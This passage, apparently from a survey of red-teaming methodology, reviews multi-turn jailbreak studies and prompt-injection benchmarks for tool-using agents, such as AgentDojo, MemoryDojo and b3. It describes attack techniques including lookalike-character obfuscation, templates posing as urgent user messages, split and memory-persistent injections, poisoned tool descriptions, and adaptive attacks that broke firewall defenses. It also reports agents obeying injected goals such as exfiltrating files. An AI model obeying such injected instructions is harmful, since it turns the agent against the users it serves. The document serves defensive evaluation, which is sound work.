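| RR (representation rerouting) | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT (latent adversarial training) | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (trains refusal partway through a reply) | 87.9% | 68.3% |
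| CYGNET (proprietary) | 70.4% | 0%, from its developers' own tests |

Human attackers in this study succeeded more than 70% of the time against LAT and CYGNET, which had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates (at most 5.8% for any single attack on LAT). The study is usually cited for this gap between human and automated attacks, but the gap doesn't describe the results for RR, where human attackers succeeded about half the time, or DERTA, which automated attacks had already broken.

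The study changed the kind of attacker as well as the number of turns. It didn't test people limited to one message, and it didn't test an automated attack that could hold a conversation, because the code for Crescendo wasn't yet public. The red teamers could also change the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two columns.

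More than 91% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the red teamers to use only one. Their tactics suggest that some of these attacks could have worked in a single turn. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, including some from a separate test of unlearning, and labeled each with its main tactic. By Sheta and colleagues' count, only 109 relied mainly on a series of harmless-looking messages that add up to a harmful request. The largest group, 156, relied on obfuscation, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters, which can fit in a single message.

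These defenses failed against skilled people using an ordinary chat window, which is what a company about to release a chatbot most needs to know. The results don't show how much the multi-turn conversation contributed to those failures.

### When memory helps the target

Jain and colleagues varied memory more carefully. The increase in success rates between the first round and round 15, reported earlier, came from a search, because the target kept no memory between rounds. Across all three targets, the rate was 0.3% after one round, 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. It was still rising when the test stopped, so the final figures also depend on the fifteen-round cap.

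In a control experiment, only attackers that could see their previous attempts won any battles. These attackers also received feedback from the scorer, which may account for part of their advantage. With this memory, Claude Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of its 18, so a weak attacker may gain little from a harness that supports search.

A second experiment tested the target's memory. Claude Opus attacked three models in three scenarios, for a total of 54 battles in each cell of this table:

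| Attacker's instructions | Target starts fresh each round | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a series of fresh sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for one continuing dialogue | 3.7% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, giving the target a memory cut the attacker's success rate almost in half. Attackers who knew they were in a dialogue succeeded even less often, 14.8% of the time. More interaction doesn't always help the attacker, because the target can remember every failed attempt and may become more cautious.

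But almost all of the drop from 57.4% to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which an assistant extracts action items from a meeting transcript that the attacker has partly written. The attacker won 13 of 18 battles there against a target without memory and one against a target with memory. Wins fell from 13 to 11 in a scenario about leaking a stored password and stayed at five in one about accepting a rejected paper. Seeing several versions of the same transcript is an obvious reason to distrust the next one, which may explain the large drop in the transcript scenario.

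In the bottom row of the table, the target with memory even lost more often than the one without. But the difference is only eight battles against two, and the attackers in the 3.7% cell had instructions that described the wrong kind of target. The instructions changed the results more than the target's memory did. An evaluator who saw only the 14.8% might mistake weak search for resistance to dialogue, when better instructions might have raised the figure.

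In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) give more evidence that a long conversation history can hinder an attacker. They ran automated attacks against six models for five turns, then gave the failed attacks five more. For an attack called X-Teaming, continuing the same conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Starting a new chat and replaying only the messages needed to reach the most promising point raised it by 17.4 points. The second method had the advantage of extra queries, which it used to find the shortest useful history. Even so, if real users can open a new chat, a harness that limits the attacker to one continuing conversation may overstate the product's robustness.

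### How budgets and judges change the ranking

Comparisons between multi-turn attacks are hard to interpret because each attack comes with its own budget and its own judge. *MT-JailBench* ran five of them on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In the first setting, each attack kept its original design and could use up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the second, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart a failed conversation. The benchmark also compared the verdict of each attack's own judge with a stricter test, in which three judges had to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

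| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks lowest in the first column and second in the last column, although its scores in the two are fairly similar. Chain of Attack falls from first to third. Foot-in-the-Door gained little from its larger budget, and most of its apparent successes no longer counted when the other judges had to agree.

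The smaller budget limits retries, restarts and total exchanges at once, so the table doesn't show which of them an attack depended on. X-Teaming can start over with a new strategy and ActorBreaker can switch to a new storyline, so the ban on restarts probably weakened both. None of these columns isolates the effect of the number of turns in a conversation.

The stricter scoring can also underestimate an attack, because an attack usually stops when its own judge accepts a reply. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a vague answer that the other two reject, even though another turn might have produced a more harmful one. Requiring three judges to agree afterwards removes false successes but doesn't let the attack continue. Foot-in-the-Door might therefore have scored higher than 12.0% if it had used the strict test to decide when to stop.

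*MT-JailBench* replaced Crescendo's components one at a time. The prompt writer had the largest effect, while the rules for revising prompts and for deciding when to restart had moderate effects. The prompt writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message after reading the previous reply, did better than those that plan every message in advance. This seems to conflict with *SEMA-Auto*, where a scripted attack performed well, but the two studies used different attackers and targets, and good training may let a prompt writer that plans in advance outperform a weak one that adapts to replies.

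### Whether a conversation is just more tries

An attacker who sends ten messages also gets ten chances to succeed. A skeptic can therefore argue that multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because they sample the target more often, and that single prompts would do about as well with the same number of tries. Novikova and colleagues discuss this objection and cite a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues for it.

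Some published comparisons don't show whether conversations succeed more often than single prompts only because they allow more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time with one, and attributes the difference to gradually steering the conversation. But if a single prompt works 35% of the time, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 88% of the time. Real retries would gain less, because some requests are much harder than others, but the comparison doesn't rule out extra attempts as the explanation. *MultiBreak* (2026) improves on this by comparing single prompts and conversations that pursue the same harmful goals, but a different model wrote the single prompts. *Not All Turns Matter* is fairer because it limits conversations to five turns and PAIR to five queries.

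*MT-JailBench* provides some evidence for the value of repeated attempts. It ran Crescendo's prompt writer repeatedly with the same general strategy, relying on randomness to vary the conversations, and ran X-Teaming's prompt writer with a different planned strategy each time. Crescendo's prompt writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming's eventually caught up. Using many strategies therefore did no better in the end than repeating one good one. Both methods held conversations, however, so the result doesn't show that a conversation is unnecessary.

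Novikova and colleagues make the most direct case against the objection. One run of their attack, with at most 20 queries, succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o. The best older attack reached only 15.6% with five runs and up to 100 queries. However, the older attacks may have been tested well below their full strength. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo reached at most 12.2% in their study, even with five runs, but 67.3% in *MT-JailBench* with ten exchanges and three judges. The studies used different judges and subsets of HarmBench, but such a large gap makes it hard to treat 15.6% as the best that older methods could do. Repetition also raised the new attack's success rate, to 42.2% with five runs.

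Jain and colleagues' control is better evidence that extra tries aren't the whole explanation, since 15 tries without memory achieved nothing. But the control compares a search with retries, so it shows that learning from failure helps, not that the target has to remember anything.

Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the conversation itself contributes to an attack's success. They took successful attacks, removed messages from the beginning, and replayed the rest in a new chat, where the target wrote new replies. In more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message was enough by itself. Five-turn X-Teaming attacks needed about half of their messages on average. The removed messages may have helped the attacker search for a prompt that works, but the target didn't have to see them.

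The remaining half of the attacks do seem to need a conversation, and the true share may be higher. The method accepts the shortest replay that works, so a lucky reply can make a short replay look sufficient. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get a firmer estimate.

Repetition accounts for much of the reported advantage of conversations, and learning from earlier replies accounts for more of it. The evidence that the target's memory helps the attacker is weaker, and in one controlled test memory mostly reduced the attacker's success. An evaluator can test a product without settling what causes the advantage, because a real attacker can use whichever method works. The harness should allow both conversations and fresh starts with the same total number of queries, and the report should give a figure for each.

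### Single-prompt results in longer conversations

The Cisco tests by Conley and Chang, in which models ranked differently on single prompts and multi-turn attacks, also show how large the gap can be. Eight of the 15 models had success rates that differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two, and the differences ran in both directions:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
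|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

All three Amazon Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test, and Cisco reported this even though it is an awkward result for a security vendor. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal, so the results don't show that conversation caused the differences. They counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. Their rate is the share of attacks that worked, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

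A model's settings can affect its results as much as the kind of test does. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, so a report should name both the model and its configuration.

Defenses can also behave differently in conversation. Sheta and colleagues studied GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. It pairs a prompt with the opening word "Sure" and computes the gradient on the parts of the model most involved in safety. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector flags any prompt whose gradient is close to it. To use GradSafe on conversations, they applied it to a sliding window of the user's messages and kept the highest score.

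They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 537 conversations from Li and colleagues' study. With windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when another model had written the harmless conversations and 0.76 when they came from real users. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the model-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates but were counted as harmless, so 90.9% somewhat overstates the detector's false alarm rate, though the rate would still be far too high for a product.

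Giving the detector more context lowered its AUC from 0.81 when scoring single messages to 0.74 when scoring the whole history, probably because ordinary messages diluted the signal. Against successful Crescendo attacks, the detector did no better than guessing with single messages, and its AUC was 0.31 with three-message windows. Those attacks scored lower than normal conversations because the attacker asks calm, formal questions and lets the model supply the harmful part, which this detector doesn't read. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, every setting was close to guessing, and scoring the full history worked best. Nobody had tuned these attacks to evade the detector, so an attacker who did would probably have more success.

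### Writing down the protocol

If the online shop now wants to test its chatbot in conversation, the turn limit should be thirty, because its threat model allows thirty messages. The shop also needs to limit the number of conversations per goal, because the turn limit alone is a poor measure of effort. *TRACE* (2026) gives one attack three conversations of up to seven turns, for a total of up to 21 exchanges. It gives a second attack three streams of ten iterations with up to five rounds each, for a total of up to 150. Exchanges that the attacker deletes should count towards the total, as they do in Novikova and colleagues' tests.

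Software can impose an unintended turn limit. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo on 200 requests, and 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt had grown beyond 8,192 tokens. The other 149 runs all succeeded. The reported success rate of 74.5% treats the crashes as failures, although some of those attacks might have succeeded with a higher token limit.

The rule for resets should state what information the attacker and the chatbot each lose, and when. The attacker may be able to delete one exchange, open a new chat or create a new account, and these aren't equivalent. The shop's chatbot keeps a customer's earlier conversations in memory, so a new chat doesn't give the attacker a fresh target. A harness that clears this memory between chats would test a system that is easier or harder to attack than the real one, and Jain and colleagues' results show that it is difficult to guess which.

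The test should also specify exactly what feedback the attacker receives. A customer sees the chatbot's replies and whether a refund arrives, but not a score from the evaluator's judge. The shop can still let an automated attacker estimate its progress with a separate judge, as a person would with their own judgment. If the shop instead shares the official judge's verdicts, the attacker may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

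Stopping rules affect what the saved conversations can be used for. In the 7,525 Crescendo attacks in *PsychoPass* (2026), every failure ran to the limit of eight turns, while successes ended after 3.3 turns on average. A detector trained on these conversations could appear to recognize successful attacks when it had only learned to measure conversation length. Feng and colleagues also point out that a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. An attack that stops at the first verdict of success will sometimes stop on a reply that the judge wrongly marked as successful. A separate judge should therefore score the result, and the attack should be able to continue if the two disagree.

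The success criterion has to specify which part of the conversation counts. Feng and colleagues' main measure scores only the last reply, but they also report one that counts a success at any turn. Scoring only the last reply can miss an attack that succeeded early but ended in a refusal. Both measures can miss harmful instructions spread over several replies that are each harmless alone, so a judge of harmful text should read the whole conversation. For refunds, the shop should check the customer's account after every turn, because the chatbot might send the money and then refuse the next request.

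## Testing agents that use tools

The online shop's chatbot can send money as well as text, which makes it an agent, a system in which a language model calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. An agent's user is often the victim, and the attacker may be a stranger who wrote one of the support tickets the chatbot reads. This stranger never sees the user's request or the reply, and controls much less than someone typing in the chat window.

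The harm may come from an action, such as an improper refund, rather than from the agent's reply, so an evaluator has to check what the agent did. The evaluator also has to check whether the agent still does its job, because an agent could avoid being hijacked by never acting.

### AgentDojo step by step

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, presented a framework that many later studies use. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has invented data, such as emails or transactions, and tools that read or change the data. In simplified form, the test loop looks like this:

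```python
for user_task in suite.user_tasks:
    for injection_task in suite.injection_tasks:
        texts = attack(user_task, injection_task)   # one text per placeholder
        before = fresh_environment(texts)
        reply, after = run(agent, user_task.prompt, before)
        useful += user_task.utility(reply, before, after)
        hijacked += injection_task.security(reply, before, after)
```

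AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each task comes with a check, written in code, that compares the data before and after the run. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four settings together had 629 cases in the first version.

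The attacker's text goes into placeholders, fixed places in the data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task lists the tool calls a correct solution needs, and the attack code uses this list to choose placeholders the agent should come across. A failed attack therefore rarely means that the agent didn't open the email. This favors the attacker, who in real life wouldn't know what the user was about to ask.

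Most attacks fill the placeholders from a template, a fixed wording with a gap for the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four templates on GPT-4o. Three succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time. The fourth, which poses as an important message from the user, succeeded 57.7% of the time. (The paper's main results give 47.7% for this template and model, so it is safest to compare figures within one experiment.) The fourth template's success rate fell by about half when its message addressed the wrong user or the wrong model.

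AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases with an injection in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the injection tasks succeed.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
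|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but it also failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks, and carrying out an attacker's goal takes the same skills. Claude 3 Opus's ASR of 11.3% is better evidence of resistance, because that model was nearly as useful as GPT-4o but followed the attacker's instructions much less often.

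An injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a language-model judge. Checks written in code avoid this problem, but someone has to write them by hand for each task.

### What the framework permits and what people run on it

AgentDojo's attack function can contain any code that returns text, and its developers wanted researchers to add attacks adapted to new defenses. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that most research on prompt injection has relied on handwritten attacks or simple heuristics. A paper that reports a low attack success rate "on AgentDojo" may have run only one template from 2024.

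In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how misleading that can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. With red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's staff wrote new attacks using a random subset of the workspace's user tasks, then measured how often the attacks succeeded on the remaining tasks.

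The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The red teamers developed the new attacks only for the workspace setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three. AgentDojo could already run these attacks, so the 11% rate resulted from a weak search for attacks.

The institute also found goals that AgentDojo couldn't express. For example, the simulated office had no command line, so no injection could make the agent download and run a malicious program. The institute added a Linux environment for this, along with goals such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. Improving only the wording of the attacks would have missed these risks.

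AgentDojo normally counts one attempt per case. On five injection tasks, the institute repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 90% after three tries, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. Averaging over the five tasks also gives a harmless email and a malicious program equal weight. Attacks with the malicious program as their goal often succeeded, which matters more to a company than the 57% average.

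About a year later, CAISI helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. One success among so many attempts is little evidence of how easy a model is to attack, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common. An evaluator who has to borrow attacks should therefore take them from tests of robust models.

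### Attacker positions that are hard to test

An attacker's position is what they can write to, when they can write to it, and what they see afterwards. The loop above handles an outsider who plants text once, before the agent starts its only task. The table shows how the loop handles other positions.

| Attacker position | AgentDojo's original interface |
|---|---|
| Plants several texts that work together | Possible, since each placeholder can hold a different text, but the standard templates repeat one instruction |
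| Plants text that the agent remembers and acts on later | Excluded, because every case has one task and a fresh environment |
| Sees what the agent did and tries again | Possible only if the evaluator builds a search around the loop |
| Sends instructions through another agent | No placeholder in messages between agents |
| Writes the description of a tool | No placeholder in tool descriptions |

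InjecAgent, another common benchmark, is narrower. It gives the model one prepared tool output and never runs the tools, so it can't test a plan that takes several steps.

**Coordinated injections.** A filter that inspects each document separately may miss an instruction that no single document contains. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can still hijack agents by splitting an instruction across separate tool outputs. *MemPoison* (2026) includes cases in which several plausible memories become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together. AgentDojo could already run attacks split across tool outputs, so their absence from most results is the evaluators' choice.

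**Persistence in memory.** Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that AgentDojo doesn't cover users who give an agent several tasks without clearing its context. In that setting, an injection could tell the agent to wait for a task that comes with the tools it needs. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise criticizes AgentDojo and InjecAgent for measuring an attack only in the session where it arrives.

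Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, filled this gap by joining AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of sessions. The agent begins each session with an empty context and whatever its memory system retrieves. The attacker adds text to one tool output in the first session and then does nothing more. An automated search refined the text for each of five memory systems, with these results for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna:

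| Memory system | ASR in the session with the injection | Share of later tasks hijacked | Sequences with at least one later hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

A single-session test would have recorded only the first column of results. The last column is higher partly because a sequence gives the attack many chances, but the rate per task was also higher on later tasks. This per-task increase occurred only with the refined texts, which the search had selected for their effect on later tasks. With unrefined texts, the immediate ASR was higher than the later rate on all five systems.

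The results also depend on what the memory already contains. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations and repeated the test on sequences that mixed the four settings. Letta's later hijacks disappeared, but Memora still had at least one in 45.2% of sequences. The shop should test its chatbot with a realistic customer history, because an empty memory could make some systems look far more vulnerable than they are.

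*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. Across four agent configurations, a planted rule changed a later decision in 59% to 76% of cases. But these percentages include only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and the task in the earlier session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. An attack's overall chance of success also depends on how often an agent stores such a rule without such a request. In more than half of the counted cases, the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no other sign of trouble, so a monitor that looks for failed tasks or strange behavior would miss them.

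MemoryDojo plants only one text per sequence, and Yang and colleagues leave multiple injections to future work. *Bad Memory* (2026) does test whether different attacks can build up in the same agent's memory. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines memory poisoning with four other kinds of long attack, across 28 environments and 644 cases.

Hofer and colleagues extended AgentDojo with two automated attacks, GCG and TAP. GCG, the gradient attack, needed new code because AgentDojo reached models only through their providers' interfaces. In TAP, a language model rewrites the injection after seeing a score, the agent's reply and the tools it called. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time.

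Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees none of that feedback. But an attacker can often get the same product, set up an account with invented data and practice there. To practice on the shop's agent, an attacker only has to become a customer. Hofer and colleagues also tested injections optimized over many tasks, for an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask, and these worked at least as well as injections built for one known task. However, injections optimized on small open models failed against GPT-5, so practicing on the wrong model may help little. A threat model should therefore separate what attackers can observe while preparing an attack from what they can observe after planting it.

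Jain and colleagues give the attacker feedback after every round, but their tests of leading models don't execute any tools. These tests score the model's written decision, so they leave out anything that might happen between the decision and the action.

**Instructions passed between agents.** Some products divide work among several agents. A developer could place such a team inside AgentDojo, and an injection in an email might then spread from one agent to the next. But the evaluator couldn't start the attack in a message between agents, which an attacker who had taken over one agent could do. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests this route and reports a success rate of 31%. *MemPoison* also has a channel for text that arrives from another agent. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests each part of a two-part attack alone, then both together, and measures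 success for the whole system. Testing the agents one at a time could miss such an attack.

**Tool descriptions.** An agent reads a description of each tool before deciding which to call, and whoever supplies the tool can put instructions in that description. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same text in either a tool's output or its description, using AgentDojo's tasks and 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker's instructions 8.8% of the time when they were in the output and 74.6% when they were in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% with the output to 6.8% with the description.

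In 44.9% of all possible pairs of models, the two models changed order between the tool-output and description rankings. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on tool outputs is almost no help in predicting its rank on descriptions. But the effect on most individual scores was small. Testing only tool outputs underestimated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 points, and two models accounted for much of the 9.1-point average. A company that writes all its own tools can leave attackers who control tool descriptions out of its threat model, but a company that connects its agent to tools from strangers needs to include them.

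### Single steps or whole runs

Building an environment with working tools takes a lot of effort, and some researchers avoid it by testing one step at a time. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) does this in its b3 benchmark. A language model keeps no state between calls, so everything that affects its next output is in the context it receives. An evaluator can therefore save that context at a critical moment, insert an attack and score the single output that follows. Bazinska and colleagues call this a threat snapshot. In one example, a coding assistant has read a file of rules and is about to write code, and the attacker has altered the file to make the assistant add a malicious software package.

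The benchmark has ten such applications, each with three levels of defense. To get attacks, the team turned the snapshots into a game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the team kept the 210 that worked best on average across seven models. Each application has 21 of these attacks, which the benchmark runs five times at each level. A model's vulnerability score is the average over all of these runs:

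10 applications × 3 levels × 21 attacks × 5 repeats = 3,150 scored outputs

Snapshots put every model in exactly the same situation, whereas two agents in a full environment may take different routes and never read the same text. Snapshots also make it practical to compare many models on varied attacks written by people. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models against direct attacks by users, poisoned documents and poisoned tool definitions. They found that turning on reasoning made most models more secure, but larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

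A snapshot mainly leaves out what happens before and after the step. It assumes that the agent has already retrieved the poisoned document, and it can't show whether a permission check would have stopped the resulting tool call. Bazinska and colleagues argue that models that are weak in a single step will also be weak over several steps, so their results give a lower bound on the security of a system. The premise is plausible, but the bound doesn't follow from it, because a model can pass every snapshot and still fail over a longer run. A product can also be safe despite a weak model if the software around it blocks the action.

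They also suggest breaking a longer attack into a chain of snapshots. This works for an attack that somebody has already mapped out, but less well for discovering a new one. Each context depends on what the agent did before, and the evaluator would have to run the agent to learn what that was.

The b3 attacks are fixed, so they can't adapt to a new model. The public version is also a weaker test than the one in the paper, because the team withheld its best attacks to prevent misuse. The withheld attacks averaged a score of 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the public ones. The benchmark also doesn't measure utility, so a model that refused every request could score very well.

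A full environment can show whether an email was sent or money moved, and it can measure the agent's useful work in the same run. Running one can be inexpensive: Debenedetti and colleagues estimated about $35 for all 629 cases on GPT-4o. Writing realistic tasks and correct checks takes more work. The shop could use b3 to choose a model, but it needs a full environment to find out whether a false support ticket can obtain a refund that its approval rules should block.

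### Are firewalls enough, or are the benchmarks too weak?

Full environments also give evaluators more chances to make mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) found that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete those tasks even if it resisted the attack. One of AgentDojo's checks also failed any agent that sent the right message plus an extra one. After the team fixed such problems, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Part of this correction is debatable, because Debenedetti and colleagues meant the score to exclude runs with harmful side effects, and an extra message may be a harmful side effect.

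Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, had a worse fault. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The original harness made agents look less robust than they were because it let the attacker force tools into the agent's selection, which the threat model didn't allow.

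The study's main experiment tested a simple defense made of two "firewalls", language models placed between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes private information that a tool doesn't need from the agent's request. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, which had grown to 949 cases, the Sanitizer alone cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. Benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%, and to 58.4% with both firewalls.

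Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks they used, but they report an attack success rate of 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. They attribute this rate to the benchmark counting harmless tool calls as attacks, which may well be right.

They then attacked the defense harder on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, first with an existing template, then with templates that disguised the instruction as routine data, and finally with a language model that had been told about the defense and refined its attempts over ten rounds. The table gives the share of cases broken by the end of each stage, for the Sanitizer and for PromptArmor, an earlier defense that detects injections and deletes them.

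| Defense | Existing template | Plus disguised templates | Plus adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

The existing template made both defenses look strong, though one of them later failed in most cases. The Sanitizer is clearly better and worth using, but it isn't enough for an agent that can move money. All three stages put text into the tool outputs that AgentDojo already lets an attacker control, so the zero came from a weak search for attacks, much like the 11% in the US experiment. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defenses support the same conclusion.

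Stronger attacks can't make up for tasks that are too simple. One of AgentDojo's defenses, the tool filter, makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data while the attacker's goal requires changing something. The filter fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

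*AgentDyn* (2026) adds tasks of that last kind, in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. It has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, daily life and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which runs its own attacks on both benchmarks. CaMeL, a defense that restricts an agent's actions with policies written for each setting, had an ASR of zero and completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn's harder tasks, its ASR was again zero, but it completed none of them, with or without an attack, for any model tested.

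## Setting the budget

An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless readers know how long the attacker could keep trying. Repeating the same attacks can raise the ASR considerably, as the US government's tests with AgentDojo showed. Evaluators have to choose both that limit and what to count.

### What a cap counts

A harness can cap queries to the target, tokens, attempts, computation, money or hours of human work. Two attacks with the same limit on one of these can use very different amounts of another.

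GCG, the gradient attack on text, is the extreme case. It takes 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR needs a few dozen. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG runs 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of only 20 tokens. GCG couldn't finish its first step under a cap of 100 queries, but a cap high enough for it to finish all 500 would let an evaluator run PAIR thousands of times on the same request.

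But a GCG query takes much less compute than a PAIR query. To test a candidate string, GCG only computes how likely the model is to begin with a compliant phrase, so there is no reply to generate or judge. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure compute in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running *L* tokens through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations. With typical lengths from their experiments and a target and judge of equal size, a GCG step of 512 queries takes about as much compute as 24 attempts with a ready-made template. The judge accounts for nearly 90% of the compute in each template attempt, and an attacker could replace it by reading the reply.

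Some attacks do most of their computation in steps that a query cap doesn't limit. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) presents an attack that averages two external queries per success but also runs the model internally, which a query count doesn't include. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, giving each the same budget of calls to the target. The most successful, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five models and needed only 3.9 target calls per request. However, it may call its own attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target.

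With a fixed token budget, longer prompts also leave room for fewer attempts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) adds long harmless text to a harmful request. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best prompt length was 1,000 tokens, which allows ten attempts. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, the best length was 10,000 tokens, which allows only five.

Human time doesn't convert into any of these units. The red teamers in Li and colleagues' study didn't have time to type thousands of prompts, but they did better than the automated attacks. An evaluator should cap whichever resources are scarce for the real attacker and record how much of the others the attack uses.

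### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt on a case succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Three hypothetical systems each have an ASR of 1% after one attempt. System A has *p* = 1% on every case. System B has *p* = 100% on 1% of cases and *p* = 0% on the rest. System C has *p* = 2% on half of its cases and *p* = 0% on the other half.

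| Attempts per case | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% |

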